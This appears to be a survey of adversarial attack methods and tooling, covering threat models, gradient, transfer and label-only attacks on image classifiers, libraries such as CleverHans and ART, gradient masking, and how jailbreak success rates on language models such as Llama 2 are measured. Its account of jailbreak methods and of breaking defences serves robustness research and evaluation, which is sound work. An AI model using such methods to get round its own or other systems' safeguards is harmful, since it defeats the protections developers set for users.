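# From gradient access to API-only probing in AI attack tooling

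## What an attacker can see, and how an attack's strength is measured

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs that cause a machine-learning model to make mistakes. Early work tried to get spam past mail filters. From about 2013, researchers turned to image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and more recently to large language models, which generate text. The first widely used attack tools assumed that testers had the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, on their own machines. Most testing of closed language models now goes through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts an input and returns an output. A tester who can only call an API knows far less about the model than one who has the weights, which raises the question of how much a failed attack through an API proves.

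What an attacker can see depends on the test's assumptions, which security researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sorts these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

### Scores, boundaries and gradients

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. With images, the attacker usually starts from a picture that the model classifies correctly and looks for a slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies.

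A classifier computes a score for each class, typically a probability, and outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose a photograph gets 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox". In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) measure an attacker's progress as the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class, which here is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50. The attack succeeds once this difference rises above zero, and the inputs for which it equals zero form the decision boundary.

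This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular class, say "fox", so the number becomes the fox score minus the highest score among the other classes, or 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines both goals for a classifier C, a true label y and an altered input x′. The untargeted goal is C(x′) ≠ y, and the targeted goal is C(x′) = y* for a class y* of the attacker's choice. The untargeted goal is strictly easier in theory, but Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice than one untargeted run. In some settings only one kind of mistake helps the attacker. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to call the malware harmless and gains nothing when it flags a harmless program.

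To move an input towards the boundary, the attacker needs to know which changes help. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the right class less probability. A common loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.36 for the cat above. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each part of the input changes. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass through the network, nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat. An attacker without the weights could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value, querying the model again and noting the difference, but would have to do this for each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

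### How far the input has moved

Image attacks normally limit the perturbation size, which is the distance between the original input and the altered one. The two most common measures of this distance are the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norms. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

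Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes them by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0, the ℓ2 size of the change is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the ℓ∞ size is 0.04. If the attacker instead brightens all four by 0.04, the ℓ∞ size is still 0.04 but the ℓ2 size is 0.08. Two attacks can therefore be the same size in one norm and differ in the other, so a perturbation size can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. A typical ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

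The limit on the norm of the change is a proxy for the requirement that the change not alter the input's true class. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't face this limit, but argue that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, which makes the norm-bounded test a useful minimum.

### Four levels of access

The attacker's knowledge varies mainly with what the target returns.

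| Access | What one query returns | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The output, plus any internal value or gradient the tester cares to compute | A model with public weights, running on the tester's own hardware |
| Score-based | Numerical outputs, such as class probabilities or the log-probabilities of tokens (word pieces) | An image-recognition API that reports confidence values |
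| Decision-based | The final decision alone | A face-recognition service that reports match or no match |
| Text-only | The generated text | A closed chatbot or language-model API |

The common term "black-box" covers everything below the white-box row, which has caused much confusion. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), who introduced the label-only Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, preferred to name attacks by the information they use. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use three settings: white-box, black-box with logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), and generation only, which groups bare labels with generated text. There is some reason to separate labels from text. A label is the verdict the attacker wants to flip, whereas a text reply carries more information, such as a partial answer or a reason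 for refusing, but someone has to interpret it.

Many real services also fall between the rows because they report scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for this setting, although they consider the setting the most likely one for an attack on a deployed classifier. They then adapted a strong score-based attack to use only the top score and allowed it 100,000 queries. The adapted attack beat the existing attack of its kind but mostly did worse than one that uses only labels. Extra information cannot hurt the best possible attacker, who can ignore it, but a particular attack with more access is not necessarily stronger than one with less.

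An attacker may also know more than what the target returns. *Wild Patterns* (2017) objects to calling API attackers "zero-knowledge", since they generally know something about the kind of data the model uses. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker knows how any defence works and lacks at most a small, replaceable secret, as cryptographers do with their ciphers.

Sometimes the attacker cannot query the target at all. A malware writer, for example, may be unable to test a program against the victim's detector beforehand. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls this "no-box" access. The usual workaround is a transfer attack, in which the attacker takes or trains a surrogate model, computes an adversarial example on it with full white-box access, and sends the result to the target. This works because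 an input that fools one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture and training data.

A transfer attack is therefore a method that can be used at any of the levels in the table. It needs no feedback from the target, but an attacker who gets feedback can use it to train a better surrogate. Papers classify transfer attacks differently. Chen and colleagues count them among decision-based attacks, while Brendel and colleagues give them their own category. A transfer attack's success depends on how closely the surrogate's decision boundaries follow the target's, so a failed attack may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match.

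### Distance, queries and money

There are two standard ways to report the strength of an image attack. One is to fix the perturbation size and report the attack success rate, which is the share of test images on which the attack reaches its goal. Without a limit on size, this rate is uninformative because it should be 100%, since the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. The other is to let the attack run until it succeeds and report how small a change it found. Brendel and colleagues use this second method and report the median squared ℓ2 distance over all test images, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

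Neither figure means much without the query budget, the number of times the attack may call the target. Many label-only attacks start with a large perturbation and shrink it, so the measured distance depends on when they stop. Query counts also show the gap between access levels most clearly. On standard image datasets with the 8/255 limit, Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks take under 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks often take orders of magnitude more queries, sometimes over 100,000.

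Queries take time and money. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's image API. At that rate, 100,000 queries for a single image would take about 56 minutes. Public services charge for each call, and an operator may treat a burst of nearly identical queries as fraud. Transfer attacks shift the computation to the attacker's own machines. Suya and colleagues argue for comparing transfer attacks by running time, since some that look weaker when given the same number of steps do better when given the same amount of time.

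### Success rates for language models

Much language-model testing concerns jailbreaks, prompts with which a user gets a model to produce output its developers trained it or set it up to refuse. The main measure is again the attack success rate, but papers use the term for several different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it usually counts goals met, where each goal is one harmful request, and that papers differ on how many tries they allow per goal.

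Their main example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Generation Exploitation, which samples many replies under different generation settings, had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, a gradient-based search for adversarial text. But the researchers scored GCG on one reply per request and Generation Exploitation on the most promising of 392, so the comparison does not show which method is better. A request that succeeds with probability 0.01 on one try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

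Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of the replies turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 tries, the best had reached 88%. The judges (the rules or models that decide whether a reply counts as a success) differed somewhat between the two experiments, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a jailbreak with many tries ought to beat plain repetition by a clear margin before anyone attributes its success to its design. Some of the requests were fairly innocent, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, which inflates every success rate measured with that list.

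Errors by the judge distort the rate further. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In a worked case from the same paper, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other.

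These difficulties partly explain why image and language-model results cannot be compared on one scale. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a more basic reason. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack and the attacker has to stay close to the original. A harmful reply from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker can write anything at any length. Judging whether such an attack succeeded is also more subjective than checking whether an image was misclassified, and companies change closed models without notice, so two teams may test different systems under the same name.

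A 90% success rate on images at 8/255 and a 90% success rate on a chatbot therefore don't show which system is weaker. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise states that success rates on such systems have meaning only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across threat models or objectives. A sound comparison keeps the target, goal, budget and judge fixed and varies the attacker's access.

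### What a failed attack proves

A single working input proves that a weakness exists, however crude the method used to find it. The input must respect the stated threat model, so an altered image that exceeds a defence's claimed limit does not break that defence. If a model merely repeats harmful text that the user has just supplied, the attack has not really succeeded, because, as Rando and colleagues observe, the output reveals nothing new.

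An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and the failure alone does not show which. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, meaning a claim that no attack within the threat model can succeed. A failed attack rules out only one of very many possible attacks.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) directly tests the second possibility. Two automatic text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, had done badly against Vicuna, an open chat model, producing toxic output in at most 8% of cases even with 30 tokens under the attacker's control. The researchers then built test cases on GPT-2, an older and easier target, using brute force to confirm that each case had a solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%, so both attacks still failed on most cases that were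 known to be solvable. Gradient attacks on image inputs, by contrast, succeeded 100% of the time against several models, including Mini GPT-4, which was built on an unmodified Vicuna. The text results alone could easily have led a reader to conclude that Vicuna was robust.

An attacker with a model's weights can do everything an API user can do and more, so a thorough white-box evaluation that finds nothing is evidence that weaker attackers would also fail. A failed API-only attack does not show that an attacker with the weights would fail. Even with the weights, a tester has to show that the attack was working properly, for instance by checking that doubling the number of steps gains nothing, or that the same attack breaks a model known to be weak. If an attack without gradients beats one with them, the cause is probably gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker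 without making the model robust. An API-only tester can add queries and try the attack on a known weak model, but cannot compare attacks with and without gradients on the target because its gradients are not available.

A failed API-only attack is evidence about attackers with similar access, a similar budget and no better method. Making more attempts adds little evidence about stronger attackers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately might find one quickly.

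## Gradient attacks and the first attack libraries, 2014 to 2018

Most attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2018 assumed white-box access. They differed mainly in how many gradients the attacker computed for each image and how the attacker used them. They replaced L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 to find adversarial examples for deep networks. L-BFGS was reliable but too slow for adversarial training, in which developers train a network on freshly made adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly.

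### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

In this formula, x is the original image, y is its true label, θ is the model's weights, J is the loss, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The ℓ∞ size of the change is therefore ε, and the attack requires only one gradient computation.

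Using only the signs of the gradient's entries, and not their sizes, makes sense under an ℓ∞ limit, which lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of the others. If the loss is linear, the attacker increases it most by changing every pixel by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.

Suppose a linear classifier has four inputs with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and no constant term, and it outputs class A when the weighted sum is positive. With every input at 0.5, the sum is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker lowers each input with a positive weight by ε and raises each input with a negative weight by ε. The sum falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 0.125. The altered input is then (0.375, 0.625, 0.375, 0.625), which lies on the decision boundary, and any larger step crosses it.

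An attacker who wants the smallest ℓ2 change should instead move in proportion to the weights. The weight vector has an ℓ2 length of √(4 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2.345, so the distance to the boundary is the score divided by this length, or 0.5/2.345 = 0.213. The four inputs change by about −0.182, 0.091, −0.045 and 0.045. The sign step has a larger ℓ2 size of 0.25, but the ℓ2 solution moves one input by 0.182, which exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 0.125.

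Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, a sign step changes the score by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are. Suppose the example gains 396 more inputs, all at 0.5, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1. Their contributions cancel, so the score is still 0.5. A sign step now lowers the score by 400ε instead of 4ε and reaches the boundary at ε = 0.00125, about a third of one brightness step on the scale of 0 to 255. The effect depends on the weights staying about as large when inputs are added, and would disappear if they shrank in proportion.

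Random changes of the same size shift the score far less. If each of the 400 inputs changes by 0.00125 up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.025, a twentieth of what the attacker needs. Training on random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes of ±ε, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

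Without such training, the same kind of network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples made from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s, where the linear argument is exact, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. These tests used ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, about eight times the 8/255 limit now common for colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or background, so people can still read the digits.

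It is less clear how well the linear explanation fits deep networks. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, because their units output either zero or their own input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly where these pieces begin and end along a line. It found that images and their FGSM examples lay on different pieces, and that the network was more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that the target class's raw score changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a path may cross many pieces with similar slopes. Still, the gradient at the original image is only an approximate guide to how the network behaves further away.

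### Many small steps: from BIM to PGD

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) with what became the basic iterative method (BIM). In its usual form it starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y))),

where α is the step size. The clipping operation returns each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid brightness range. An attack with 20 steps costs 20 gradient computations.

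The extra steps matter most in targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM and its iterated version on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, with randomly chosen target classes and no limit on the size of the change. FGSM reached the target for 2% of images and the iterated version for 99%. FGSM changes the image in only one direction, and for most target classes, no image along that direction is classified as the target.

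Iterative attacks took more computing time, and their advantage on digital files did not always carry over to photographs. Kurakin and colleagues also showed their altered images to the classifier through a phone camera. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, FGSM's changes remained effective when photographed, while those of the iterative methods did not.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues recognised the iterated sign step as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under constraints. After each step, the attacker projects the point back to the nearest allowed one, which for an ℓ∞ limit is the same as clipping. Their version starts from a random point within the limit rather than from the original image, and the attacker can run it from several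 starting points and keep the best result.

Mądry and colleagues based their argument for PGD on an experiment in which they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from each of two datasets. The runs ended at many different points, but for any one image nearly all reached a similar final loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better adversarial examples than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist, since the experiment can only show that PGD rarely finds them.

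They then trained networks on PGD examples and attacked them with varying effort. The results for one MNIST network, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.3, show how much measured accuracy depends on the effort put into the attack.

| Attack | Runs × steps | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 × 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 1 × 40 | 40 | 93.2% |
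| PGD | 1 × 100 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 20 × 40 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 20 × 100 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The measured error rate more than doubles, from 4.4% to 10.7%, although the network is the same in every row. The gap was wider for their network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. That network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

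These networks were trained on PGD examples, so they were hard to attack by any method. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that training on FGSM examples lowered the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when ε is large, a network trained this way learns to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and shows no robustness to PGD. A developer who used FGSM for both training and testing would have missed this weakness.

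Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier defence paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly 70% of the time, so the attack must have been weak.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the perturbation size and look for a high loss within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier output a chosen class t. A gradient method cannot work on this directly, because the output label jumps from one class to another and gives no hint of how close the next class is. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimise a sum, which for the ℓ2 norm is

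‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ),

subject to every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1. The term ‖δ‖₂² is the squared size of the change, f measures how far the classifier is from choosing t, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

For f they use what later authors call a margin loss:

f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Z stands for the logits, which the network's final softmax function turns into probabilities. Suppose the logits are 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", and the attacker wants "fox". The margin is 6 − 1 = 5, and it falls as the "fox" logit approaches the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two are equal, and the optimiser can then improve the result only by making the change smaller. With a higher κ, the attack continues until "fox" leads by κ, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence.

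Carlini and Wagner chose this function after trying seven. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which most earlier attacks had used. It found changes about three times as large as those found by the best function. They traced the difference to the constant c. For some functions based on probabilities, the gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on, and the optimiser moved quickly towards the target class without keeping the change small. Logits vary much more evenly, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

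The right value of c still depends on the image. If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is almost unchanged, so the attack fails. A c that is too large lets the attack succeed but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use 20 rounds of binary search to look for the smallest c that works.

Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values in range with a change of variables. Each pixel becomes ½(tanh(w) + 1), and the optimiser adjusts w instead of the pixel. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step would also keep pixels in range, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, such as Adam, which they used.

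Carlini and Wagner's attack runs 10,000 optimiser steps for each of the 20 values of c, so one image and one target class take 200,000 gradient computations, compared with one for FGSM. Most of these steps add little, since Adam usually came within 5% of the best result in the first 1,000. Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack was 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones and about 10 times slower than the iterated sign method, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

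The extra computation helped most under the ℓ2 norm. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear at each step. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the advantage over the older iterated sign method was small, and in one comparison on CIFAR-10 the older method found the smaller change (0.0078 against 0.0092). At least on undefended networks, a tester working with an ℓ∞ limit therefore loses little by using the iterated sign method, which takes less computation.

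Attacks on defensive distillation showed why the details of the loss matter. This defense trains one network, then uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape. It divides the logits by a "temperature" during training but not in use. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits had a mean total size of 482 after distillation at a temperature of 100, compared with 5.8 without distillation. Logits that large push the softmax outputs so close to 0 or 1 that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds them, which makes the gradient exactly zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoided the rounding because the margin loss uses the logits directly, and it succeeded on every image.

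Even an older attack could break defensive distillation with small changes. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then reached the target class for 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same scaling restored FGSM's gradients, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

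### CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

By 2016 a defence's published accuracy could depend heavily on who had written the attack code. CleverHans, a software library released that year, was meant to fix this with reference implementations of each attack that everyone could run. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that without such a standard, a good score may mean either a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack. Mistakes are easy to make, and the report itself prints the FGSM formula without the sign function, which gives a different attack.

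A CleverHans user supplies a model object, a thin layer of code that gives the attacks a standard way to call the network. The user then creates an attack object and sets its parameters, such as the maximum size of the change to the image, the step size and the number of steps. The library was built on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, which computes the gradients automatically. The attack returns a TensorFlow expression that produces the altered image when the program evaluates it.

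CleverHans standardised the attacks and their settings but left the datasets and their preparation to the user. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library's version, the attacks used and all parameter values. If a bug fix changes a benchmark result, they raise the main version number so readers know that older figures are no longer comparable.

They also claim that researchers who use the library can be confident that high accuracy means a robust model. That goes too far, because shared code removes only one reason for a misleading score. A model can still score well because the attack is weak, even if the attack is implemented correctly. Their sample sentence for reporting results gives 97.9% accuracy under FGSM alone, the kind of test that Mądry and colleagues found too lenient.

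*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) measures robustness by the smallest perturbation that succeeds, rather than by accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. The user supplies a model, a criterion for success, a distance measure and an attack. The criterion can require the model to predict any wrong class, predict one particular class, or drop the right class from its top five. Foolbox's version of FGSM searches for the smallest ε that works, whereas CleverHans leaves the choice of ε to the user.

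Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation for an image is practically impossible, so Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest one found. Foolbox made this easier by working with PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks, so testers no longer had to rewrite an attack for each one. It can also combine one model's predictions with another's gradients, which lets testers attack a model that has no usable gradients.

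The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM researchers released in 2018, covers more kinds of model. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes wrappers for neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and others. The user puts the trained model inside a wrapper, which offers the same commands for every framework. Every wrapper needs a method that returns predictions. Only white-box attacks also need methods that return the gradients of the loss and of the class scores, so a user with only a prediction function can still run the other attacks.

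ART also includes defences, detectors for adversarial inputs and tampered training data, and robustness measures. A user can attach a defence to the wrapper so that the attack runs against the defended system. Foolbox and ART soon offered label-only attacks too, but gradient attacks made up much of the early libraries.

All three libraries remain available, and ART was updated most recently. A June 2026 record on OpenTrain, a site that matches papers with code, dates the last change to ART's repository to 12 December 2025. Foolbox's latest release, version 3.3.4, dates from 4 March 2024 according to PyUp, which tracks Python packages. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, still listed that release as the latest in June 2026, with about 13,800 downloads in the previous month. The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto has taken over CleverHans from its original maintainers. As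 of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed 45 open issues for CleverHans and no code changes since 10 April 2024. Old code is adequate for repeating an old experiment, but a tester who uses it to test a new defence may miss several years of stronger attacks.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation was an early case of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which argued for robustness against an attacker with white-box access but offered no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the defences relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, where the design of the defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients. They circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, within the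 limits that each paper had set.

Some defences shatter the gradient by including an operation that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces the problematic operation with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the approximation replaces each sudden jump with a ramp. If a defence only cleans up the image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors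 largely average out.

Defences that resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network cause a different difficulty, because a gradient computed on one run may be a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off units at random, ten draws per step were enough. This takes ten times as much computation but no additional access to the model.

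Other defences run a long optimisation loop on the image before classifying it. Differentiating through the whole loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, and the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. One solution is a change of variables, x = h(z), with h chosen so that the loop leaves x unchanged for every z. The attacker can then adjust z and skip the loop when computing gradients. Another solution is BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues used against PixelDefend, a defence that moves each image towards ones that a generative model considers more likely.

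For four of the defences, the original and the new results compare as follows.

| Defence | Main obstacle for the attacker | Accuracy its developers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered gradients | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as patch replacement | Shattered and random gradients | Over 60% | 0% |
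| Random resizing and padding | Random gradients | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced robustness while appearing to increase it. Adversarial training alone left about 50% accuracy at the same limit, more than with the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoded inputs and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

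The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence only approximates the closest image, and its errors disrupted that attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining protection is hard to call robustness, because it comes from the defence not working as designed.

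Several warning signs can reveal gradient masking before anyone builds a new attack. One is a single-step attack that beats an iterated one, which should do at least as well. Another is an attack that still fails on some images when there is no limit on how much it can change them. A third is a success rate that does not rise when that limit is loosened. A fourth is finding an adversarial example among 100,000 random points near an image after the gradient attack has found none. The published results for thermometer encoding also contained a warning sign. Examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not catch every case.

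The defences' developers had the weights, the code and complete knowledge of the defence, but even with full access, a weak attack gives false assurance. One team had tested stochastic activation pruning with only a single gradient step. Another, which developed random resizing and padding, dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then carried out such an attack.

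Athalye and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. A library can supply the optimiser and the basic attack, but the tester still has to find the operation that breaks the gradient and choose a replacement for it. They also recommend combining attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 50% against each attack, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks from 2020, made such combinations routine.

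The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either, though the claim for one was only 16% accuracy at half the usual limit. The other was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, who had already checked for all the warning signs in their paper. On CIFAR-10 at roughly 8/255, Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47%, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported.

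## Attacks made on one model and used on another, 2016 to 2018

A gradient attack needs a model's weights, but in a transfer attack those weights belong to a surrogate rather than the target. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between networks, and from 2016 researchers used this to attack models on commercial services without seeing their weights.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

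An attack transfers when a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out the effect for changes small enough that the target's loss is nearly linear. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε moves the image by ε along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by

ε × ‖g‖ × cos φ,

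where g is the target's gradient and φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would follow g itself and raise the loss by ε × ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose a two-pixel image has a target gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε is 0.1. A white-box attacker raises the loss by 0.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 with the target, so the transferred attack raises the loss by 0.48. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) is at right angles to the target, so the transferred attack does not raise the loss.

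Demontis and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a separate 5,900, and never queried the targets. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned more closely with the target's. Simple surrogates also tended to work better than complex ones of the same type. A complex model's loss has local peaks that depend on its training data, so an attack may climb a peak that the target's loss doesn't have.

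The smallest change that fools the surrogate is a poor choice for transfer, because it lies just past the surrogate's decision boundary and the target's boundary may be slightly further out. Demontis and colleagues therefore change the input as much as the perturbation limit allows, to maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong class.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had earlier looked for related gradients by comparing their signs, since FGSM makes the same change to an image on two networks whose gradient signs all agree. They compared a target with nine surrogates on the 10,000 MNIST test images. A chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of data depart from independence, gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813, against 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digits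 are, and agreement grew as the surrogate trained. The scores show that the gradients are related, but a higher score did not mean better transfer, since attacks made on the surrogate with the lowest score transferred best.

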